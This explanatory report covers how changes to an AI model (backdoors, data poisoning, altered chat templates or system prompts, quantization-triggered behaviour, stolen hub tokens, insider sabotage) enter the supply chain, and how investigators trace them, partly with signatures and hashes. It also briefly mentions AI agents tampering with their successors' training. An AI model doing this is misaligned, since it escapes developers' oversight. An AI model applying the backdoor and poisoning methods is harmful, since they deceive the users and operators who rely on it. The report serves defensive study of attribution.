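# Tracing a modified AI model to the point in the supply chain where it was changed

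## The companies and files between a model's training and its use

An AI model often passes through several organisations before anyone uses it. One company trains and publishes it. Others train it further for a particular job, convert it to a smaller format and upload it again, and a hosting company may then run the result and sell access to it. Each of them can change the model. If a user later finds that it misbehaves, for example by writing unsafe code for one customer and sound code for everyone else, somebody has to work out who made the change and at which step, which is usually called attribution.

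A *modification* here means any change made after a stated reference version, such as the official release, to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it responds) or to the files and instructions that govern how it runs. A *stage* is a step at which a party can make such a change: training, fine-tuning, conversion, distribution or hosting. The *entry point* is the stage at which a modification first became part of the model. Finding the entry point does not settle who is to blame, because someone with a stolen password can make a change at a stage that another party controls.

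### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long list of weights together with a description of the network they belong to. Training sets the weights by repeatedly having the model predict the next fragment of a text, comparing the prediction with the real text, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Kimi K2.5, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights. Researchers can decode parts of a model's weights, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code to see what it does. When a developer publishes the weights for download, people call the model open, or open-weight.

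Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can change every weight, but a method that takes less computing power leaves the original weights alone and trains a small extra set of numbers called an adapter, most commonly a LoRA adapter. A publisher can release the adapter as a separate file, or add it to the base weights and release the combined model. According to *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a course page on releasing models, the separate file holds only the adapter's weights and settings, while the combined model holds both sets of weights in one. Someone who receives only the combined model can't directly inspect what the fine-tuner added. Adding an adapter to the base weights is called "merging", as is blending two or more complete models into one, for instance by averaging their weights.

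Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023, used 4-bit weights to fit a model of that size into an ordinary computer's memory. Quantization loses some precision and sometimes some quality. The rounding also changes nearly every stored number, and the result depends on the tool. In a test in *Scale-QLoRA* (2026), five independent programs, one of them run twice, produced six 4-bit versions of one fine-tuned model from Llama, Meta's family of open models. No two of the six matched bit for bit across all 224 layers. Even without tampering, then, a converted file differs from its source and usually from other conversions of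 the same source.

Chat models also come with a chat template. Like any language model, a chat model continues a single piece of text. The template is a small program that turns a conversation into that text by putting markers around each message and its role, such as user or assistant. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, two models with the same base can expect different markers, and the wrong ones make them perform drastically worse. The system prompt is a message with another role, "system", that gives the model standing instructions on how to act. It usually opens the conversation, and end users often never see it. In the guide's example, a one-line system prompt makes the model answer like a pirate. Anyone who edits the template or the system prompt can therefore change how a model behaves without changing its weights.

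### From developer to application

The *developer* is the organisation that trains the base model. A *fine-tuner* trains it further and passes on the result, a *converter* changes its file format or numerical precision and republishes it, and a *distributor* stores and passes on the files. A *host* runs the model on its own machines and sells access to the answers. The last party in the chain builds an application on the model.

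Open models are distributed mostly through model hubs, websites that store model files for others to download. Hugging Face operates the largest, which holds more than two million models according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025). Each model has a repository with a history of changes and, in many cases, a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model and can name its base model. If the uploader names a base, the site displays the new model as a fine-tune, adapter, quantized version or merge of it. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains that the site infers the type unless the uploader sets it. The site relies on uploaders for this information, and *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying on a model card. Many models have no card.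 *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports that 67% of the 1.86 million models examined had one.

The same researchers used these declared links to draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded derivatives over five generations. Five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies came directly from IBM's model. Of these 18, only two fine-tunes had descendants of their own.

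Converters now account for much of this traffic. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Among the most popular models, the share of downloads going to quantized ones rose from 3.8% in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original, so even a well-documented conversion has its own page and change history.

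One company can act at several stages. In February 2026 the founding team of llama.cpp joined Hugging Face, so the company that runs the hub also employs the core maintainers of a widely used conversion tool. Hosts can also take part in training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how its engineers trained Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, and then applied reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good solutions to practice tasks. The resulting model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0 for the base model. During the reinforcement learning, a hosting company, Fireworks AI, ran the model to produce the practice answers, and Cursor sent Fireworks updated weights at every training step.

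Composer 2 also shows how easily a buyer can miss a stage. Cursor's launch materials did not name the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor confirmed the link to Kimi after users spotted references to it and pressed the company. A Cursor vice-president said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Moonshot said the arrangement was an authorised commercial partnership, but a customer who had read only the launch post would have had no reason to consider Moonshot as a possible source of odd behaviour.

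The table sets out what each party can alter and what it typically knows about the stages before its own.

| Party | What it can change | What it can see of earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, training code, network design, all weights, the original chat template | The data it collected or bought, often without knowing who wrote a given text or label |
| Fine-tuner | All weights, or an adapter; the template and settings | The base weights and whatever the developer published about them |
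| Converter | Every stored number, the file format, the template; it can also train the model before converting it | The files it downloaded and their model card |
| Distributor | Any file it stores, the card, and which version a download link delivers | Upload history and account names on its own site; nothing of the training |
| Host | Which model it loads, the precision, the template, hidden instructions, filters on the answers | The files it loaded and their card |
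| Application builder | Its own system prompt, documents it adds to a request, filters on the answers | The host's answers and documentation |

Access to the model narrows further down the supply chain. A party that holds the files can inspect the weights (white-box access). Some hosts return the probabilities the model gives to each piece of text along with its answers (grey-box access), while a customer who gets only answers has black-box access. Knowledge of a model's history is patchy at every stage. *AI Supply Chains*, by Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), describes the chain as a graph in which each point is a model or dataset and arrows lead to whatever someone made from it. A party generally knows the points directly before its own and perhaps the ones before those, but rarely the whole graph. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British company Plexal and Oxford University's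 Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, reports a survey in which 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain. With only 18 participants, the figure is no more than an indication. Developers also disclose less than they did. By Longpre and colleagues' count, the share of downloads that went to models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

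### Backdoors and poisoning

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a rare phrase or a name. The model works normally on all other inputs, so a test without the trigger won't reveal the backdoor. Plexal and GCSCC list several places where one can be introduced: the original training data, the fine-tuning data, the weights themselves through direct editing, and the documents that a deployed system looks up while answering. They note that someone may corrupt the fine-tuning after the model has passed its safety checks. A backdoor can also be built into the network's design. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite research in which an attacker could plant that kind by poisoning the data, compromising the training software, or editing the file that defines the network, so even a fully understood backdoor may have more than one possible entry point.

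Poisoning means planting training examples so that a model trained on them acquires behaviour its trainer did not intend. The poisoner needs no access to the model and may only have to put text where a developer will collect it, or slip examples into a dataset that a fine-tuner buys. Poisoning is one way to create a backdoor, but a dishonest trainer can also create one openly in its own data. A poisoner may also only want to make a model worse in general. If a fine-tuner trains a model on poisoned examples, fine-tuning is the entry point, even though someone else wrote the examples. Such cases are harder to trace when a firm buys its data or labels from contractors, because it may not know where they came from.

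### The comparison with software

Meiklejohn and colleagues use software supply chains, which are much older, as a guide to those of AI models. A program relies on components written by other people, called dependencies, and a build turns its own source code into the finished file, or artefact, that users install. In their comparison, the training data corresponds roughly to some of the dependencies, the training code to the source code, the training run to the build, and the trained model to the artefact.

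Known attacks on software have counterparts in AI. Interfering with a training run corresponds to attacking a software build. According to press reports from October 2024, ByteDance had fired an intern for doing this. Poisoned data, a corrupted base model and a compromised training framework are like compromised software dependencies. Someone can also upload an altered artefact, take over the repository that stores it, or give a malicious model a name similar to a famous model's and wait for people to choose it. The proposal that publishers sign their models addresses altered uploads and compromised repositories, but attacks on the training itself need other methods.

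The comparison is useful for listing the places where an attacker could act. It is weaker when someone wants to work backwards from the finished product. Hopkins and colleagues contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with AI components, which mix "like a blended soup". They give this a formal definition. Let *v* be the final model, let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the models and datasets behind it, and let *h* with the matching subscript stand for the operation that produced each one. The chain is non-modular if two different sets of operations,

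(*h*ᵥ, *h*ₐ₁, *h*ₐ₂, …) ≠ (*h*′ᵥ, *h*′ₐ₁, *h*′ₐ₂, …),

give *v* the same behaviour. Wherever that holds, an investigator who has only the behaviour cannot tell which history produced it.

### A coding assistant that treats one company differently

Suppose a developer releases an open model. A fine-tuner trains it into a coding assistant and publishes the result. A third party with no ties to either quantizes the assistant to 4 bits and uploads the smaller files to a hub under its own account. A host loads those files and sells access to a software firm, which connects the service to its programmers' tools.

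One of the programmers then notices that the assistant's code switches off a security check, but only when the request contains one particular company's name. The check uses a certificate to confirm the identity of the server at the other end of an encrypted connection. Without it, the code still runs, but anyone able to intercept the traffic can pose as the server and read or alter the data.

A milder version of this has happened. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, on 50 coding tasks with 121 variants of the system prompt, five times each. The model wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no trigger words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. The testers ran the published weights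 themselves, so DeepSeek's app and hosted service could not explain the difference. They did not know the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. They suggested that training it to follow official political values might have accidentally given certain words negative associations. A smaller Llama model trained on R1's answers showed much the same pattern, often more strongly, so a model can apparently pick up a behaviour from training data that another model generated.

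The cause of the disabled certificate checks could lie at any stage of the supply chain. The developer could have trained the model to disable them, or collected web pages where somebody had planted examples of this. Perhaps the company once published sample code with the check disabled for testing, and the model learned from it. The same things could have happened with the fine-tuner's smaller dataset. The third party could have trained the model a little more before rounding the weights, or left the weights alone and written a chat template that looks for the company's name and adds an instruction. Someone at the hub, or a thief with the uploader's password, could have swapped the files. The host could have loaded a different model from the one it advertises, or added a line to a hidden system prompt. The buyer's own tools might be feeding the assistant old in-house code that talks to that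 company's servers.

The buyer has the assistant's answers, the model name on the host's price list, and a model card that the uploader wrote.

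## Detecting a change, locating it and naming who made it

With only that evidence, the buyer can't tell whether anyone changed the model. A full investigation would have to establish five things: that the model differs from a reference version, that the difference is unauthorised or harmful, at which stage it entered, who caused it, and what they intended. Anyone who says that an uploader "planted a backdoor" asserts all five. Each needs its own evidence, and an investigator may establish one but not the next.

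### The five findings

| Finding | Example for the coding assistant | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | The host's files do not match the fine-tuner's release | Whether the mismatch matters |
| Lack of permission, or harm | The host's copy has a template that disables certificate checks for one company | Where the template came from |
| Entry point | The fine-tuner's files are clean, and the 4-bit files on the hub are not | Who put the template there |
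| Actor | A particular person edited the template | Why they did it |
| Intent | That person wanted to expose the company's traffic | |

A difference means little by itself, since even a legitimate conversion produces one. Whether a comparison shows a difference also depends on the reference. If the developer's own training produced the disabled checks and the host runs the official release unaltered, comparing the host's model with that release will show no difference. The investigator would have to compare it with an earlier version, such as a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

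Whether a change is authorised does not depend on whether it does harm. A licence may let anyone quantize a model, so a conversion that ruins it is still authorised, while an engineer may improve a model without approval. A change can also have one party's permission but not another's, as when a host adds a hidden instruction that its customers never agreed to. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on attacks against advanced models, cover changes that are either secret or unauthorised. They point out that senior executives can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. An executive who had a model trained to favour their own interests might break no internal rule, so an investigator has to state whose permission was missing.

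To find where a change was made, an investigator looks for a clean version and an altered one with a single stage between them. This doesn't show who made the change, which could be the work of an employee, an intruder or a stranger who wrote some of the data. Even if the investigator identifies the person, the intent may be unclear, since the template in the example could be sabotage or a test-server workaround that somebody forgot to remove.

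Investigators need not detect a change, locate it and name who made it in that order. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and the trained model then let users bypass its safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne take this from an account that Pliny co-wrote, so Pliny disclosed both the change and who made it.

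### How investigators attribute cyberattacks

Investigators of computer break-ins have faced the same problem for longer. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides their work into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intrusion worked. On the operational level, they combine technical and other evidence into competing explanations of how the attacker organised the operation and what sort of attacker it was. The strategic level covers who is responsible, why they did it and how to respond, and it involves political judgement. For a modified model, finding what changed and where the change entered the supply chain is mostly technical work, while establishing who made the change and why is largely strategic.

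Rid and Buchanan argue that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. The code used in an attack rarely reveals a motive, so more technical detail doesn't necessarily help, but other kinds of sources may. In 1998 American officials discovered that intruders had been taking files from the Defense Department, NASA and several universities, and named the campaign Moonlight Maze. Investigators started from the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human informants and old aerial images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. For a tampered model, the equivalent evidence would be payment records, private messages and interviews, which the weights don't contain.

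"The actor" can also mean several things. Clark and Landau (2011), in *Untangling Attribution*, distinguish the owner of the machine that an attack came from, the machine's location, and the individual responsible. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* adds the party ultimately responsible, who may not have carried out the attack themselves. Tsagourias and Farrell (2018), in *Cyber attribution*, consider this "mastermind" more important than the physical perpetrator. Investigators sometimes have to identify an individual before they can identify the organisation behind them. Rid and Buchanan describe how a CrowdStrike researcher connected an online nickname to a real person through registration data, then used that person's photographs to identify a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

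They also warn that investigators may see what they expect to see. For example, CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 and Tibet could lead an investigator to conclude that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, though CrowdStrike thought this unlikely.

### An honest fine-tuner and a stolen account

Suppose the fine-tuner of the coding assistant acted in good faith but used a public dataset in which a stranger had planted examples with disabled certificate checks. The entry point would still be fine-tuning, but two parties would have contributed to the change. The fine-tuner ran the training that changed the weights, and the stranger wrote the examples that made the change harmful, so a report that named only one of them would be misleading.

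The stranger who poisoned the data may never have heard of this fine-tuner. Banerjee and Aarne explain that people who poison public data can't control whether their text survives filtering, gets chosen for training or has the effect they want. Even a full confession might show only that the poisoner meant to corrupt some model, not this one in particular. Whether the fine-tuner should have checked the data more carefully is a separate question about fault.

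A stolen account creates the opposite problem, because the records point to somebody who did nothing. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2023 search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face. A token lets a program act on behalf of an account, so whoever finds one can upload files under the owner's name. Some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. If a thief used a token to replace the 4-bit assistant, the hub's history would show the correct time and account, but the account's owner would not have made the change.

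Clark and Landau call this pattern a multi-stage attack. An attacker at computer A breaks into B, uses B to enter C, and attacks D from there. The owners of B and C may appear to be the source, but they are victims of security flaws in their own machines. The investigator has to work backwards through the network addresses, each of which points to a machine but doesn't identify the person using it. The uploader's account in the example is in the position of B or C. Its login records are still useful because they may contain the address of the previous machine in the chain. They also help to test the uploader's story, since a dishonest uploader can claim that somebody stole the password.

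### Insiders

An insider already has legitimate access, so a login alone is not a sign of wrongdoing. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024. The case is unusually well documented, but two years later the people involved still disagree about much of it.

ByteDance said in an internal notice that the intern had written and altered code to attack a research project's training in June and July 2024, because the intern was dissatisfied with how the team shared its resources. According to 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, five former colleagues have signed a longer account, in which the sabotage began in March. They say the intern first targeted an image-generation project called LlamaGen, adding random noise to weights used in training, and from April a larger video project called Goku. They also describe a change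 that made the order of the training data depend on the clock, so the team could not replay a failed run to find the cause.

*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives the intern's former colleagues' account of the investigation. When a few machines among many behaved abnormally, the team could not tell whether the hardware, data, settings or code was at fault. On 30 July 2024, a member happened to notice altered code on one machine, in the software that feeds data to the model. Login records showed that only its owner and the intern had used that machine. The next day, the team found files in the intern's personal directory that appeared to be for disrupting training.

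The logins alone left two candidates, and the files pointed to one of them. In an October 2026 interview, the intern admitted to part of it, describing about five interventions over roughly ten days with a program that stalled or stopped one other intern's jobs. By the intern's account, the other intern had been taking people's computing resources and shutting down their programs, and complaints to the team leader had achieved nothing. Everyone agrees on who made the changes and at which stage, but identifying the intern did not tell the team everything the intern had changed, and the extent of the changes and the motive remain in dispute.

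The team also had no finished, clean model to use as a reference version, so it had to compare the alterations with the code it had meant to run. A court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's separate claim for 8 million yuan in damages. 凤凰网 reported in October 2026 that ByteDance's appeal was pending.

Evidence of intent often comes from outside the computer system. In another Beijing case, which involved deleted files and no altered model, an engineer wiped 89 terabytes of a company's AI data and claimed to have thought it was no longer in use. The deletion command would have looked the same whether or not this was true. According to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, investigators found messages in which the engineer had agreed to run an acquaintance's models on the company's machines. They concluded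 that the engineer had deleted the data to make room for those models. The engineer was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison.

An insider at a company that hosts its own model may only need to edit a few lines of text to change how the model behaves. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic, but did not publicly name the person. By xAI's account, the change was made at the hosting stage, since the prompt was part of the running service. Users could see that Grok was behaving strangely, but they had to take xAI's word that the change was unauthorised.

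The party that benefits from a change to a model may not be the one who made it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular party's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The paper mentions a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A pattern like that gives investigators a lead, but an employee could have added it without being asked, or training could have produced it by accident.

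### Harm that comes from a combination

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack built from two files that each look harmless. One is a wrapper, code that prepares requests for the model and processes its answers, and the other contains the wrapper's settings. Together they change what the user sees without changing the weights or the training data. The researchers tested the attack on fifteen systems, some with open models and some with closed ones.

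If a change leaves the weights untouched, an investigator who compares only the weights with the official release will find no difference. The investigator has to compare every file that controls how the model runs, and consider the files together.

In the attack that Arif and colleagues studied, one party supplies both files, so there is a single entry point and a single actor. If a distributor instead provided the wrapper and the host took its settings from a public example, each file would have its own entry point. The harmful behaviour would begin at the host, where the two files were first combined, even if the host did not know what they would do together. An investigator would have to report where each file came from and where they were combined. To show that this was an attack and not an accident, the investigator would also need evidence that somebody knew about both files.

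### What attribution is for

Few investigations need all five findings. Rid and Buchanan observe that the damage usually determines how much effort goes into attribution, and that a company may simply improve its defences after an intrusion that did no obvious harm.

Working out which other models are affected requires knowing where the change was made. If the disabled certificate checks came from the developer's training, every model derived from the base is suspect. If they came from the third party's conversion, the fine-tuner's original and other people's conversions of it are probably clean, but that third party's other uploads need checking.

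Repair also depends on where the change was made, since replacing the host's copy achieves little if the model was changed earlier in the supply chain. Repair may not require knowing who made the change, unless whoever made it still has access and can do it again. Former colleagues of the ByteDance intern say that the intern took part in the team's meetings to work out what was wrong.

How much error is acceptable also depends on the purpose. Clark and Landau take the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers. To stop it, the defenders only have to identify and block enough of those computers, and blocking an innocent user for a few minutes by mistake does very little harm. To punish the organiser, they must identify a person, which can wait until the attack is over but has to be right. Similarly, a hub can hide a suspicious model for a day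 with little harm to an honest uploader, whereas a false public accusation could ruin that uploader's reputation. For legal liability, the actor's identity, their intent or neither may matter, depending on the claim.

### Whether the risk of being identified deters anyone

Attribution could also deter attackers who expect to be caught. Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker. They think states are the most likely, because states have the skills, money and strategic motive, but describe them as "constrained by attribution risk". A government caught attacking American companies faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. Insiders risk prosecution, although Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether US computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model using their legitimate access. Terrorist groups risk prosecution or military retaliation, and mostly lack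 the skill for anything beyond crude poisoning of public data. The fourth kind is AI agents with goals their developers did not intend, which might tamper with the training of their successors. It is unclear how the prospect of exposure would restrain them. Banerjee and Aarne give ordinary criminals low priority because ransomware and theft pay better.

A state that privately knows who attacked it must still convince people who did not take part in the investigation if it wants sanctions or another joint response. Clark and Landau write that retaliation requires full certainty about the attacker, but that standard seems too strict. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, in which governments weigh the evidence against what is at stake and lose credibility if they do it badly. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, notes that investigators have attributed much of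 the significant cyber activity, contrary to conventional wisdom.

That record comes from cyber operations such as break-ins, where investigators can study network addresses, reused tools and the attackers' working hours. A state that enters a developer's network to alter a model runs the same risks. An attacker who poisons public data, however, may never touch the developer's systems, and Banerjee and Aarne write that poisoned examples can leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system". Their report opens with a fictional attack in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into an AI company to study its data filters and then flood public code repositories with poisoned text. The company discovers that its coding model is compromised only nine months after release, and the break-in would be the best lead to the operatives. Fear of being identified therefore probably deters states more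 from breaking in or recruiting insiders than from poisoning public data, where the main drawback is a less predictable result.

Independent investigators can make an accusation easier to believe. Eichensehr (2020) argues that public attribution is more likely to strengthen defences and deter attacks when many investigators, inside and outside government, take part. *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* (2019) reports that those outside government tend to publish sooner and in more technical detail. CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the US Democratic National Committee several months before the American government officially did. Outsiders can also investigate an open model, because they can download it. They can't inspect a developer's login records or a host's system prompt without the company's cooperation, so an accusation based on those will mainly convince people who already trust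 the company.

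## What signatures and hashes can show

If a publisher has signed a model, anyone with a copy of the files can check whether they are the ones the publisher signed, without seeing the company's internal records. The result narrows down the stages at which the model could have been changed.

### How a publisher signs a model

Signing starts with a hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and with a modern hash function nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash.

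A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model reads. If a publisher signed each file separately, somebody could mix files from different releases and every signature would still be valid, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). The Model Signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, avoids this problem. The publisher lists all the files with their hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list once, as *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* by Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explains. The signature goes into a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model.

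Large models take a while to hash. A program by Meiklejohn and colleagues can split a big file into pieces *C*₁ to *C*ₙ, by default of one gigabyte each, hash every piece, and then hash the list of results:

*H*(*H*(*C*₁) ‖ *H*(*C*₂) ‖ … ‖ *H*(*C*ₙ)),

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. On a powerful server, hashing and signing took about 1.5 seconds for a Llama model with 8 billion weights. For the version with 405 billion weights, whose files came to 2.3 terabytes, it took 32 minutes. All but about half a second of that went on hashing.

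A digital signature relies on a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The specification allows publishers to use long-lived keys, but a thief who obtains one can sign files in the owner's name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by using a new key each time:

1. The publisher's computer creates a pair of keys for this one signing.
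2. The publisher logs in to an account with an approved company, such as Google or Microsoft, which issues a token confirming who logged in.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that account. The certificate typically expires after about ten minutes.
4. The publisher's computer signs the manifest. It no longer needs the private key.
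5. The computer sends the signature, the certificate and the signed hash to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to change or remove old ones. Rekor returns a proof that it has added the entry.
6. The publisher puts the signature, certificate and proof next to the model for others to download.

Rekor's proof uses a tree of hashes. Each entry has a hash, and neighbouring hashes are combined into new ones until a single hash remains at the top. The proof contains the neighbouring hashes along the path from the new entry to the top. Anyone can use them to recompute the top hash, which matches the log's top hash only if the entry is in the log.

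To verify a model, the user tells the program which account should have signed it. For its Granite models, IBM gives the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com. The program checks the certificate, the signature and the log entry, then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Verification still works after the certificate has expired, because the log records when the model was signed. In Red Hat's demonstration, a copy of a Granite model passed the check but failed after the tester deleted one settings file.

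The log also lets publishers look for signatures they did not intend to make. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue employee who releases a model in the company's name. The log can't prevent the release, but it holds a public entry that the company can find if it checks.

### What follows from a match or a mismatch

*Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) explains that a successful signature check is evidence that nobody has modified the file since it was signed and that the signer controlled the private key at that moment. An investigator can use this evidence to infer where a change entered. Let *F* be the running file and *h* the hash that party X signed for it.

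- If *H*(*F*) = *h*, and nobody misused X's key, any modification in *F* was already there when X signed. It entered at X's stage or an earlier one.
- If *H*(*F*) ≠ *h*, then *F* is not the file that X signed. Provided it started out as X's file, somebody changed it after X signed.

A valid signature leads back to the signer, who may have unknowingly passed on somebody else's change. Google therefore overstated what signing can show when it wrote, in an early proposal for signing models, that a tampered model would either fail verification or lead directly back to the attacker.

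A mismatch is also easy to misread, because the change that caused it may be unrelated to the harm. A host might have edited a harmless setting in a model that was already writing unsafe code. An investigator has to run the signed version to see whether it misbehaves too.

Suppose the third party who quantized the coding assistant signed its 4-bit files, and the host lets an investigator hash the files it loads. The table shows what the investigator could conclude about the disabled certificate checks.

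| Result | Where the behaviour could have entered |
|---|---|
| The host's files match the signature, and the model disables the checks when the investigator runs it separately | The developer's training, the fine-tuning or the conversion |
| The host's files match, but the model writes safe code when run separately | Something outside the signed files, such as the host's hidden system prompt or the buyer's own tools |
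| The host's files do not match, and the signed version writes safe code | Distribution or hosting, or the buyer's own tools |
| The host's files do not match, but the signed version also disables the checks | The developer's training, the fine-tuning or the conversion; somebody also made a later change |

The tests in the table have to include the company's name. In the cases that leave three stages, the investigator can test the fine-tuner's release and then the developer's. If those parties also signed their files, the signatures confirm that the investigator is testing what each of them released, but only the tests can show which versions are clean.

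A buyer who receives only the model's answers can't do these checks alone, because they have no file to hash. The host would have to hand over its files and show that they are the ones it runs, which requires evidence other than signatures and hashes.

### When in its stage a party signs

A signature can't show whether or when a model was changed before it was signed. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), points out that an insider could alter a model after training but before publication. If the developer signs only at publication, the altered model gets a valid signature. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. If the two sets of hashes differ, somebody changed the model between the two signings.

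Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step, including when a hub receives the model and when somebody uses it as the base for further training. The method assumes that nobody has compromised the training systems, because an intruder who controls them can change the model before the first signature.

### Why conversion breaks the chain

Quantization, merging and full fine-tuning all produce new weight files, which the developer's original signature does not match. A separate adapter leaves the base files unchanged, so a user can still check them against that signature, but the adapter needs its own signature.

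In the coding-assistant example, the third party can sign its 4-bit files, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) explains that the new signature shows who published the files, not that they came from the fine-tuner's weights. A dishonest converter can sign a model with a backdoor, and that signature will be just as valid.

The converter could instead sign a statement giving the hashes of the original files and the result. This links the two, but only if the converter is trusted. To confirm the link, somebody has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

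In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories with models in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp uses, and checked whether they recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion to that format. Of the 198 suitable for the study, none did. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics that tell the conversion program which weights matter most) were available for up to 148. All 198 lacked a record of how the conversion program was built, including the compiler settings and the type of processor. GGUF has no standard field for this information, which partly explains why no repository had a complete record.

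They then tried to remake eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same converter. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one file. After they added the precision used for each block of weights and changed one compiler setting where necessary, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on an ordinary PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of llama.cpp, and none of the setups they tried reproduced it.

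Until converters record these details, a mismatch could mean tampering or a different computer. The compiler setting controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Switching off single rounding removed most of the differences between results from the two types of processor that Liu and Tsai tested, and it did not measurably reduce quality in the one model they checked. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not switch off single rounding by default.

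Even an exact match would leave two gaps in the coding-assistant case. Liu and Tsai compared only the weights, so their test would not reveal a chat template that a converter had altered. An attacker can also prepare full-precision weights that behave well until they are rounded to lower precision. The fine-tuner's model would then pass every test and the 4-bit version would fail, so the converter would appear responsible. Repeating the conversion could clear the converter, since an identical result would show that the conversion had added nothing beyond the rounding.

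### Three levels of signing

CoSAI sets out three levels of maturity for organisations that sign models:

- At level 1, *basic artifact integrity*, the signature ties the contents of the files to the identity of whoever made them.
- At level 2, *signature chaining and lineage*, signatures also link a model to the models and other components it came from.
- At level 3, *structured attestations*, the publisher adds signed statements about how it made the model, how the model performed in tests and which rules it meets. A company's software can check these automatically before it loads the model.

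At level 2, the fine-tuner of the coding assistant would check the developer's signature before training, then sign a statement identifying both the base model and the assistant. The converter would do the same with the assistant and the 4-bit files. An investigator could start from the host's copy, follow the statements back to the developer, and test the model at each step.

The chain stops at the first party that does not take part. CoSAI expects that companies at different levels will have to work together, and advises them to keep whatever partial checks are still possible. If the developer and fine-tuner both work at level 2 but the converter signs nothing, the investigator can trace the fine-tuner's release to the base model but can't connect the host's files to either.

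A signed statement can also be false. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide whom to trust and stop trusting anyone who turns out to have lied. A false statement still helps with attribution, because the signature makes it hard for the signer to deny having made it. When CoSAI published the levels in September 2025, the OpenSSF tool's developers still planned to add signed records of a model's origin in later releases.

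### What a valid signature leaves open

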